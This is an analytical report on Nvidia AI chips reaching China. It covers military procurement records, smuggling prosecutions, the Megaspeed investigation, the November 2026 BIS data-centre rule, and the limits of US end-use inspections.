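In 2005 the world's fastest computer, which the United States had built to simulate nuclear weapons, reached 281 trillion calculations per second in a standard test. The server's figure is a theoretical peak rather than a test result. The server also has only about a thirtieth of that machine's memory, so it couldn't hold the same simulations, but it would still be a serious tool for a missile designer.

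Password cracking can also be done with a few chips, because each guess is independent and the chips need to exchange little data. In January 2024, a military cyber unit in Beijing sought to buy four servers with A100s and required them to run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

Nvidia also argues, more persuasively, that China has enough domestic chips for every military use, "with millions to spare". The New York Times cites an estimate that Huawei will make millions of chips in 2026, and the Chinese military has awarded contracts to companies that advertise their use of Huawei chips. If a laboratory that is refused an H200 can buy a Huawei server instead, it can continue its project, but it will have to rewrite software and its computing will be somewhat slower.

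Military units kept asking for Nvidia chips by name years after the controls began, even though Chinese regulations encourage them to buy domestic products. They presumably thought the chips were worth the extra trouble. Some may just have wanted to keep using programs written for Nvidia's software, and the demand may fade as Huawei's software improves. The records end in 2025, so they can't show whether it has faded since.

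Gregory Allen, a technology analyst who used to work on AI weapons at the Pentagon, said in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China and that some had gone to military AI researchers. Jensen Huang told lawmakers on 1 December that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to customers who would divert them to China. Both statements could be true, because the notices name dealers, not Nvidia, as the sellers.

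### Has anyone passed on the design?

There is fairly strong evidence that military users have obtained Nvidia chips or computing time on them, but almost no public evidence that they have gained design knowledge from the chips. The New York Times noted that it was unclear whether any military body had bought chips to take them apart, look for vulnerabilities or copy the technology.

When the notices give a purpose, it is nearly always to run software, such as a language model, a simulation or hashcat. The clearest published example of use in a weapons project also involves running software on the chip. According to Shephard Media's *China turns to US-made AI chips to boost hypersonic weapon performance*, researchers from Dalian University of Technology and the Beijing Power Machinery Research Institute reported in 2024 that they had put one of Nvidia's small Jetson modules in a hypersonic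 vehicle to improve its engine's performance.

Northwestern Polytechnical's management school stated an ordinary purpose and bought two H200s. There is no sign that the school intended to dissect them, but a laboratory that wanted to could buy them the same way.

A chip designer could make much better use of the results of reverse engineering than a missile institute could. Changkuai, the Nvidia partner whose inventors share names with Sugon's, has a website registered to Hygon, AMD's former Chinese licensee. Hygon's largest shareholder is Sugon, which the United States has accused of building supercomputers for the PLA. If these companies are as close as they look, engineers who design competing chips for a group with military customers may have easy access to an Nvidia partner. Nobody has shown that Changkuai received a restricted chip or that Hygon took one apart.

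## Smuggling cases and third-country data centres

Criminal cases sometimes show where a Chinese dealer got its Nvidia chips, because investigators can seize shipping papers, read group chats and follow bank transfers. Procurement notices rarely include this information. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions.

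All five cases concern exports without a licence, so they provide no direct evidence of how approved buyers behave. They are still relevant to licensing because in most of them somebody gave the seller a false account of who would use the chips, and BIS relies on similar accounts when it approves H200s for China.

### The Texas case

Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million. He bought them through his company, Hao Global. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, and both pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export.

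The Wire China reconstructed the deals from court papers. In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 baseboards, each carrying eight H100s, for $10.8 million:

$10,800,000 ÷ (60 × 8) = $22,500 per chip

He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States. The real buyer was in Shenzhen, and the chips went there through Singapore and Hong Kong. A sale inside the United States needs no export licence, so no official checked the buyer.

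Hsu next ordered 2,400 chips, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. This time the real buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics firm that a Shenzhen company appears to control. BIS agents detained the first part of the order in Atlanta in February 2025. The ring then sent chips to warehouses around New York. Workers there covered Nvidia's labels, and other people described the goods to customs as ordinary computer parts.

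In May 2025 BIS received information about a warehouse in New Jersey, sent in an undercover agent and removed the chips. The smugglers, who thought thieves had taken the chips, paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account and lost the chips again when they came to collect them.

Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong ran the relabelling and that Benlin Yuan organised the team that inspected the chips before the ransom was paid. Both pleaded not guilty. Yuan headed the American subsidiary of Beijing Asiacom, which manages data centres for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. All four companies now have approval for H200s. Yuan's link to their contractor does not show that the chips were meant for them.

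Lenovo says Hsu lied to it, and nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part. But *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the local US attorney called Hao Global "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". Orders worth $160 million from such a company should have prompted a closer look at where the money came from.

### The case against people tied to Super Micro

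In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with diverting servers made by Super Micro, a large American manufacturer. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* gives two sums that press accounts often conflate. An unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors have publicly traced at least $510 million of those servers to China, but only for shipments between late April and mid-May 2025. The total that reached China could be anywhere between the two sums.

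At an assumed $400,000 for a server with eight chips, the smaller sum would buy:

$510,000,000 ÷ $400,000 × 8 = 10,200 chips

According to the indictment, the group forged records naming the Southeast Asian company as the user and filled a warehouse with non-working replicas for inspectors to count.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts: conspiracy to break export controls, smuggling, defrauding the government and obstruction of justice, according to 聯合新聞網's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*. He has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to. His plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Super Micro is not a defendant and said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending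 AI servers to China*.

If the charges are true, this is a worse failure than Lenovo's, because Liaw and Chang helped a buyer deceive their own company's compliance staff, whereas Hsu was an outsider who deceived a seller. In response, two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, urged the Commerce Department to pause its licences for China and Southeast Asia because it could no longer rely on executives "who have a financial stake in the outcome", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Export Licenses Must Be Paused, Senators Tell Lutnick* (2026). Licensed H200s began to arrive in China a few months later.

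### Other prosecutions

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California company Earthmade Computer. He is accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* lists three counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money.

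| Case | Sum | Pleaded guilty | Other defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | $160 million of chips, exported or intended for export | Hsu, Hao Global | Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million allegedly sent to China | Sun | Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang is at large |
| Earthmade | More than $300 million of servers | None reported | Lui, arrested in October 2026 |

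Smaller cases involve much the same route. Prosecutors in Tampa allege that a company posing as an estate agency sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and that law enforcement stopped it from sending 50 H200s as well. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a separate alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company and ship them through Thailand.

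In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips had entered China. The nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

Sentences may be much shorter than the 20-year maximum. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The profits can be large. Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about $61,500 each for two H200s in October, nearly three times what Hsu paid Lenovo per chip, although the university's price may have included other hardware.

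### Megaspeed

The largest open investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That made it Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia.

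American investigators suspect that Megaspeed passed large numbers of these chips to Chinese companies, but they have not announced any charges against it. The size of its purchases is weak evidence on its own, because until November 2026 a cloud company in Malaysia could often lawfully rent Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. The main question is whether the hardware is still in the data centres where Megaspeed said it would be.

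EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, the same month BIS agents and Singaporean officers checked a site in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

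Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations when it bought servers, and whether servers shipped to Malaysia were then sent elsewhere. Officers questioned Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, but did not find enough evidence to charge her. Singapore later barred her from returning. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the chips "did not even enter Singapore", because Megaspeed had only routed the purchases through it, The Korea Times reported.

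On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, with a presumption that it will refuse any licence. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports complaints from Congress and the Treasury about how long this took. The listing came at least 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and, on the longest reading of the timeline, more than two years after some officials began to suspect the company.

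Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. Apex Enterprise Solutions, another of the listed companies, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake and said Apex had never redirected restricted chips. An Entity List decision requires only reasonable suspicion, so the listing does not settle that dispute. BIS has also approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba, which is odd given that its subsidiary is listed.

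### Jensen Huang's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026.

Speaking of smuggling in general, Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell servers to cloud companies and data centres. He attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He again denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

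He was less forthcoming about Megaspeed. He said Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He also said Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had put Megaspeed on the no-sell list after some of Nvidia's inspections of shipments were blocked. The blocked inspections gave Nvidia a good reason to stop selling to Megaspeed, but they don't show where the chips are.

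Huang's dates are hard to reconcile with close supervision. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that he learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024 but first suspected that anyone was diverting chips "around 2025". Nvidia did not bar sales to Megaspeed until mid-2025. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that members of two House committees said Teter, whom they had questioned the day before, contradicted Huang. The members did not publish a transcript, so outsiders cannot compare the two accounts.

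Senator Warren made the most specific allegation at the hearing. In her opening statement, she cited reports that Megaspeed's chips were turning up in data centres in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Matching the serial numbers of chips there to Megaspeed's purchases would come close to settling whether the reports are true.

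### Estimates of the total

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The best-known estimate, published in June 2025 by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, drew on public evidence such as press reports of smuggling networks. It put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. A month later the Financial Times, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That would be about 20,000 chips at $50,000 each, including each chip's share of the server.

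The prosecutions provide a rough check. At the same assumed price, the sums in the four cases with figures come to:

10,200 (Super Micro) + 7,000 (Texas) + 6,000 (Earthmade) + 450 (Tampa) ≈ 24,000 chips

This total includes some chips that agents seized, and it covers about three years. If all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers went to China, it would rise to about 63,000. Either way, prosecutors have found far fewer chips than the median estimate for 2024 alone. They have probably found only a small part of the trade, but the estimate could also be too high. Its range is wide enough to be compatible with almost any view of how well enforcement works.

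Selling H200s legally may reduce demand for smuggled ones, but it does much less to reduce demand for smuggled chips of newer generations. Reuters reported in early 2026 that a senior American official believed DeepSeek might have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which BIS does not license for China.

### The BIS rule of November 2026

Instead of smuggling the best Nvidia chips, Chinese companies could rent them abroad. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. BIS had long treated such rental as a service rather than an export, so much of it was legal.

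The rule that took effect on 19 November closes most of that gap. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will give a company based in a restricted country access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H200s. The restricted countries are Macau and the two dozen places under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The limit covers a single site or several linked ones.

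Suppose a data centre in Johor has 5,000 H200s. It can rent 1,000 of them to a German carmaker without a licence, but it needs one to rent them to a Chinese AI company or to that company's subsidiary in Singapore. It also needs a licence if the carmaker uses its share to train a model for the Chinese company, since Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers indirect customers as well as direct ones. If the data centre takes on the Chinese company two years after the chips arrived, BIS treats the change as a new transfer.

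Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are and keep records of how it checks them, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Existing arrangements above the limit must be licensed within 90 days, by 17 February 2027.

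The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even when no Chinese customer is involved. BIS reviews these applications case by case. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, but National Law Review (2026) notes that their suppliers must report each transaction monthly.

The new rule would have made several of the smuggling schemes harder. Prosecutors say Lui's shipments looked valid when they left Los Angeles because exports to their stated destinations did not then need a licence. Under the new rule, an official would have reviewed the supposed buyer first. The rule would not have stopped Hsu's first deal, which looked like an ordinary sale inside the United States.

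### Objections to the rule

Beijing called the controls "economic coercion". BIS issued the rule without the usual prior notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so companies had three days between seeing the text and having to comply. They can comment until 19 January 2027.

The law firm Katten points out that the rule contradicts itself on at least one point. It exempts computing used only for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network, but its introduction says operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days. This matters a good deal to a company like ByteDance. The gap in the earlier rules may also have been narrower than many operators assumed, because BIS now says an existing rule already required a licence where a company from a restricted country was the main user of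 a data centre's capacity. BIS has invited operators to report past breaches.

The limit itself is generous. On 750 H200s, the 2.8 million chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's final training run would take:

2,800,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 3,700 hours, or about five months

A Chinese company could therefore train such a model without a licence while staying under the limit. It could perhaps train faster by renting just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, since only the capacity of linked sites is added together. BIS chose a threshold that slows the training of the largest models, which is its stated aim, and a weapons laboratory that needs eight or even eighty chips falls far below it.

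### Measures in Singapore and Malaysia

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia enforces American export controls as such, but Singapore does prosecute people who lie to suppliers. PC Gamer's *Singapore case of fraudulent AI chip shipments to China* reports that in 2025 Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting who would use servers from Dell and Super Micro, and that police were investigating 22 people and companies. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and it was unclear whether they stopped there. Fraud is easier to prove than an export offence because prosecutors need only show that the buyer lied, not where the servers ended up.

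Singapore is less central to smuggling than its sales figures suggest. Companies from many countries place orders through offices there, and only about 2 per cent of what Nvidia's customers buy through Singapore is delivered there.

In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule gives Malaysian officials legal grounds to stop a shipment to China, but it works only if someone declares the shipment honestly or officials inspect it.

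### Who ends up with the chips

Court cases are good evidence of how chips leave and which checks failed, but they are a biased sample of smuggling. Lennart Heim, now an independent analyst, was surprised that the ring in the Texas case operated inside the United States, where the police are most active. American agents are also most likely to find rings of that kind. Tips exposed both the New Jersey warehouse in the Texas case and the Singapore fraud, so a careful ring whose members kept quiet might never appear in court. BIS has also lost experienced staff since 2025, which would reduce the number of cases even if smuggling stayed the same.

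The cases provide much less evidence about who uses the chips. The Texas papers identify a logistics company as one buyer and do not name the other. The Justice Department's account of the Super Micro indictment refers only to customers in China. Lui's case comes closest to identifying a state user. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that he sold to "the Chinese government", which could mean an army laboratory but also a tax office or a public university.

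Press reports sometimes name a user without showing how it got the chips. CNBC reported that the Chinese satellite company Chang Guang had trained an image-analysis model on 16 A800s. CNBC also linked the company's satellites to Iranian surveillance of American bases. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*, Nvidia replied that it had not sold A800s since 2023. Chang Guang could have bought the chips legally before then.

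Nvidia argues that building a data centre from smuggled parts makes no sense, particularly because the company refuses to repair them. But military users can manage with far fewer chips, and Heim thinks shipments of a few thousand may be going to military users or research institutes. Even the Tampa ring's 400 chips are far more than a laboratory would need for reverse engineering. The Justice Department's announcements do not allege that any of these buyers wanted chips to take apart, but smugglers would have little reason to ask buyers how they planned to use them.

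## Inspections and their audits

BIS can send an officer to see whether a buyer still has its chips. These visits, called end-use checks, are the agency's main way of learning what happened to a licensed item after delivery. An officer can usually confirm that a large machine is where the licence requires it to be, but will find it much harder to notice a single missing chip or computing time sold to the wrong customer.

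### How a check works

A pre-licence check takes place while an application is pending, to establish whether the buyer exists and does the business it claims to do. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery, when an officer looks for the goods and asks how the buyer is using them.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure. Specialists search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions and propose checks for approval. They notify the foreign government or the company, and the inspector arranges a date through the US embassy. After the visit, the inspector writes a report and recommends a rating, and a BIS supervisor makes the final decision.

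Most inspectors are export control officers, who are Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agents posted to embassies and consulates. BIS also sends agents from the United States under its Sentinel Program.

The buyer gets a letter naming the transactions under review, according to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*. During the visit, the officer asks for air waybills, invoices and customs declarations, and asks to see the item or evidence of what became of it. For a delivery of H200s, the officer would most naturally count modules, checking their serial numbers against the shipping records.

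A favourable rating means the buyer is complying with the licence and the regulations. An unfavourable rating means the officer found signs of a breach, such as goods in the wrong place. An "unverified" rating means the officer could not finish the check, for example because the company refused entry or the officer could not find it.

### What follows a refusal

After an unverified result, specialists must put the company on an internal watch list so that officials examine its later applications more closely. The specialists can also nominate it for the public Unverified List. BIS can list a company there without proof of wrongdoing if the company cannot account for the goods, nobody can confirm it exists, or its government blocked the visit.

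A listed company can no longer receive American goods under licence exceptions, which let exporters ship some controlled items without applying for a licence. For goods that need no licence, it must sign a statement agreeing to future checks. H200s need a licence anyway, so the listing would mainly disrupt the buyer's other purchases and give officials a reason to refuse its next application.

Under a policy in place since October 2022, BIS starts proceedings to move a company to the harsher Entity List if a foreign government's refusal is still preventing the check 60 days after the company joined the Unverified List.

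### How many inspectors and checks

BIS had seven export control officers in December 2020 and 11 in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He said its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Congress decides the final amount (Sheppard Mullin, *More Guards, No Guides*, 2026).

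The Bureau of Industry and Security's page *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists two officers in Beijing, whose office also covers South Korea, and one in Hong Kong. The page still gives the old total of 11 officers, so there may now be more.

Worldwide, the number of checks has grown steadily. BIS conducted more than 1,100 in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023), and more than 1,500 in 2023, according to the same outlet's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* gives 1,840 checks in 73 countries. Only 54 of them were pre-licence checks, in a period when BIS was processing about 30,500 applications a year:

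30,500 ÷ 54 ≈ one pre-licence check for every 565 applications

Pre-licence checks could be very useful for AI chips, because they are designed to catch buyers like Maginfra, whose listed address turned out to be a small locked room.

The latest published figures for China come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). They cover post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong together.

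| Fiscal year | Verifications approved |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The total of 642 is about 0.007 per cent of the 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong in those years. That percentage understates the coverage because, as BIS objected in its reply to the Russia audit, most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm products, pose little risk. The share of licensed AI chip shipments that officers inspect would be a fairer measure, but BIS has not published it. All these figures predate the first H200 deliveries.

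### China's terms

China obstructed American inspectors for years, until the two countries' commerce ministries agreed on procedures in an exchange of letters in April 2004, according to *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). Representatives of China's ministry often attend inspectors' meetings with companies, the South China Morning Post reported in *US tweak to export controls forces China tech entities to cooperate* (2022).

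The agreement did not guarantee access. A BIS official told the Senate that Beijing had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*. The verifications in the table for those years were presumably either done in Hong Kong or approved but never carried out.

Since December 2024, Chinese rules have explicitly required a Chinese company to get the ministry's consent before accepting a foreign government's export control visit. Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) says that a company that accepts a visit without consent risks fines and suspension of its business. Timewell's *China export control whistleblower system 2026* adds that people can now report this violation to the authorities.

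The need for the ministry's consent puts an approved buyer under conflicting rules. US regulations require foreign recipients of controlled goods to show their records to BIS on request. If BIS asks to visit Tencent and the ministry refuses, Tencent must break either Chinese law or the US rules. The consent requirement also rules out surprise visits, so a buyer that had lent out some servers might have time to get them back.

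### What the auditors found

Both audits of BIS found poor follow-up. Of the 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong, 99 were still open months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. Specialists had not closed the other 76 on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot send reminders.

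The 23 missed visits, under 4 per cent of the total, did less damage than the delays after completed visits. In 13 cases the specialists had not put companies with bad results on the watch list, so those companies could have kept buying without extra scrutiny.

The Russia audit shows how rarely a failed check leads to public listing. In the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, 94 checks related to Russia and Belarus ended as unverified:

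- In 2022, none of 29 led to a place on the Unverified List.
- In 2023, 8 of 65 did.

One company that was not listed had ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover. Nomination is optional, so not every omission broke the rules, but specialists admitted they should have nominated the companies in 19 cases.

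Many ratings were also poorly documented. The auditors examined 157 checks, most of them rated unfavourable or unverified, and found that 111 had no shipping documents or other evidence in the case system. Specialists later produced some of the missing documents, but for seven checks they could find nothing, not even the officer's report.

BIS rejected the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that visits are only one part of enforcement, but it accepted the auditors' recommendations on China. It also said that almost 20 per cent of the Russia-related checks had produced an unfavourable result for the company, and took this as a sign that the checks work. The checks evidently catch some suspicious buyers, but specialists choose targets that look risky, so the figure can't show how many bad buyers the checks miss.

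An officer can enforce only the conditions in the licence. *Export Controls* (2025), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reports complaints from other departments that BIS sometimes did not consult them before removing conditions they had agreed on. BIS said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with standard terms. GAO also found that BIS had not made an agency-wide, long-term staffing plan since 2016.

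### Machine tools for a missile plant

In 1994 the Commerce Department licensed the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas to sell machine tools to a Chinese state company, CATIC. The tools came from a plant in Ohio that had made parts for bombers and missiles. CATIC was supposed to use them at a machining centre in Beijing to make parts for civilian airliners.

Six of the machine tools that McDonnell Douglas exported to China for a machining centre in Beijing ended up more than 800 miles away in Nanchang, at a factory that made military aircraft and cruise missiles. The company told the Commerce Department in 1995, and GAO investigated the following year. The Beijing centre had never been built. In 2001 McDonnell Douglas, by then part of Boeing, agreed to pay a civil penalty of about $2.1 million.

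The case shows that a buyer can break a licence's conditions even when the seller has staff in the country and a continuing business relationship. Such a relationship still helps reveal breaches, since the exporter was the first to report this one. The tools were among the easiest goods to trace because they were few, large and hard to install. A chip module is harder to trace because it weighs only a few kilograms and fits in a suitcase.

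### Inspecting every fast computer

In 1997 Congress ordered the Commerce Department to inspect every computer above a set speed that American companies exported to some 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. Commerce fell well short, partly because China let in few inspectors.

GAO reviewed the policy in the late 1990s and found that a visit could help detect or deter the physical removal of a computer but did not establish what the computer was being used for. A weapons designer could run simulations on it before an inspector arrived, then show the inspector a weather forecast.

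GAO reviewed post-shipment checks again in 2004. Commerce had completed checks on about 6 per cent of the licences it approved for countries of concern from 2000 to 2002. Officials often did not check compliance with the licence conditions, some lacked the technical training to do so, and some buyers did not know the conditions.

The government also had to keep raising the speed limit as computers got faster, and by 1999 an Apple desktop computer exceeded it. Verifying every machine is practical only when there are few of them, and BIS has already approved about 880,000 H200-class chips.

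### How the Pentagon monitors exported weapons

Under its Golden Sentry programme, the Pentagon keeps a much closer watch on weapons that the US government sells or gives to other states. American officials count the most sensitive ones, such as Stinger and Javelin missiles, by serial number and inspect their storage sites. The recipient government accepts these inspections as a condition of the transfer, and American military staff are usually stationed in the country.

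Even so, the Pentagon's inspector general reported in January 2024 that serial-number inventories were overdue for about 59 per cent, by value, of the most closely monitored equipment sent to Ukraine. The delays suggest that full counts are hard to complete in wartime, even when the recipient government badly wants American help. They do not mean that anyone diverted the equipment.

BIS could inventory AI chips by serial number, as the Pentagon does with missiles, but it wouldn't have the same relationship with the recipients. China is a rival, and the buyers are companies that need permission to let anyone in. The Pentagon can also learn more from an inventory, because a missile still in its bunker has not been fired, while a chip still in its rack may have been used by anyone.

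### Sampling a data centre

Suppose a buyer should have 10,000 chips and an officer checks a random sample. If D chips are missing and the officer checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is roughly:

P = 1 − (1 − D ÷ 10,000)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the chips are gone, a sample of 59 is enough:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

If the buyer has removed only one chip to take it apart, the officer finds the gap only if that chip happens to be in the sample:

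59 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.6%

| Chips missing | Chance that a sample of 59 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 59 |
| 100 | 45% | about 295 |
| 10 | 6% | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 9,500 |

A small sample therefore works well for detecting large-scale resale but is nearly useless for detecting the diversion of a few specimens to a laboratory. The 100 missing chips in the second row would be more than enough for many military projects, but the officer would fail to notice the loss more than half the time.

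These figures hold only if the officer picks the serial numbers and the buyer can neither prepare nor choose which racks to show. The officer also has to be sure that each module is real, and not a replica like those alleged in the Super Micro case.

Counting every chip is feasible, at least at one site. With eight chips to a server, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers. If reading the serial numbers took two minutes per server, one officer could finish in about 42 hours, or a week's work. Software can list the serial numbers faster, but the officer then has to trust the output of the buyer's machines, and electronic location checks have the same problem. Getting permission to count and interpreting any gaps are harder than counting.

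### Missing or broken?

Accelerators fail often enough to hide a small theft. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it reported 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faulty memory in 54 days. At that rate, 10,000 chips would have about 900 such faults a year:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) × 10,000 ≈ 900

Many of these faults probably needed only a restart. But if one in ten required a new module, the site would still remove about 90 modules a year. An officer who found ten empty slots would be told that the modules had failed, and this would usually be true.

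Inspectors would learn more by asking for failed modules than by counting working ones. A supplier normally wants a failed part back before it honours a warranty, so inspectors could use its records to find any buyer that reported many failures but returned few parts. The buyer could still claim to have thrown the modules away, unless its licence required it to keep or return them. Before a module was returned, a laboratory could also have X-rayed it or copied its firmware, though it could hardly have stripped the die layer by layer and put it back together.

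### Who used the computing power

Inspectors cannot tell who used the chips by counting them, because remote use does not move the hardware. BIS now treats remote access as a form of diversion (The Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026), but its inspectors still work mainly by visiting buildings and reading shipment documents.

To check how the chips are used, an inspector would need the buyer's customer list, billing records and logs of who ran which jobs. The buyer produces all of these and could leave a customer out, and even accurate records may name only a reseller. An inspector could look for inconsistencies, such as chips that drew full power for a week with no paying customer. That would take specialist training and much more time than a normal visit, and the Chinese ministry would have to allow it. The buyer could also say that it had used the chips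 for its own research.

### Would the threat of lost supply be enough?

The think tank IAPS concludes in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that verifying who uses chips and for what is "nearly impossible" once they are in China. It argues that buyers can quietly redirect chips or share access to them, that American exporters cannot make Chinese cloud companies screen their customers, and that nobody could monitor what the chips compute even if the screening worked. The Institute for Security and Technology calls verification "structurally very difficult" because the United States has little leverage inside China.

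Both judgements are based on what a buyer could do undetected, not on evidence of what approved buyers have done. They seem right about verifying how the chips are used, but "nearly impossible" is too strong for verifying where they are. BIS has completed well over a hundred checks in China since 2022, and inspecting a proper sample of a shipment would reveal if a large part of it were missing.

The opposing view is that inspectors don't need to see everything, because a large buyer would not risk its supply for a few chips. The best evidence is from October 2022, when BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List and introduced the 60-day deadline. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese companies then began asking for the visits that Beijing had been putting off. BIS completed more than 90 checks in China in the following months. The threat of losing American technology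 therefore changed the behaviour of both the companies and their government.

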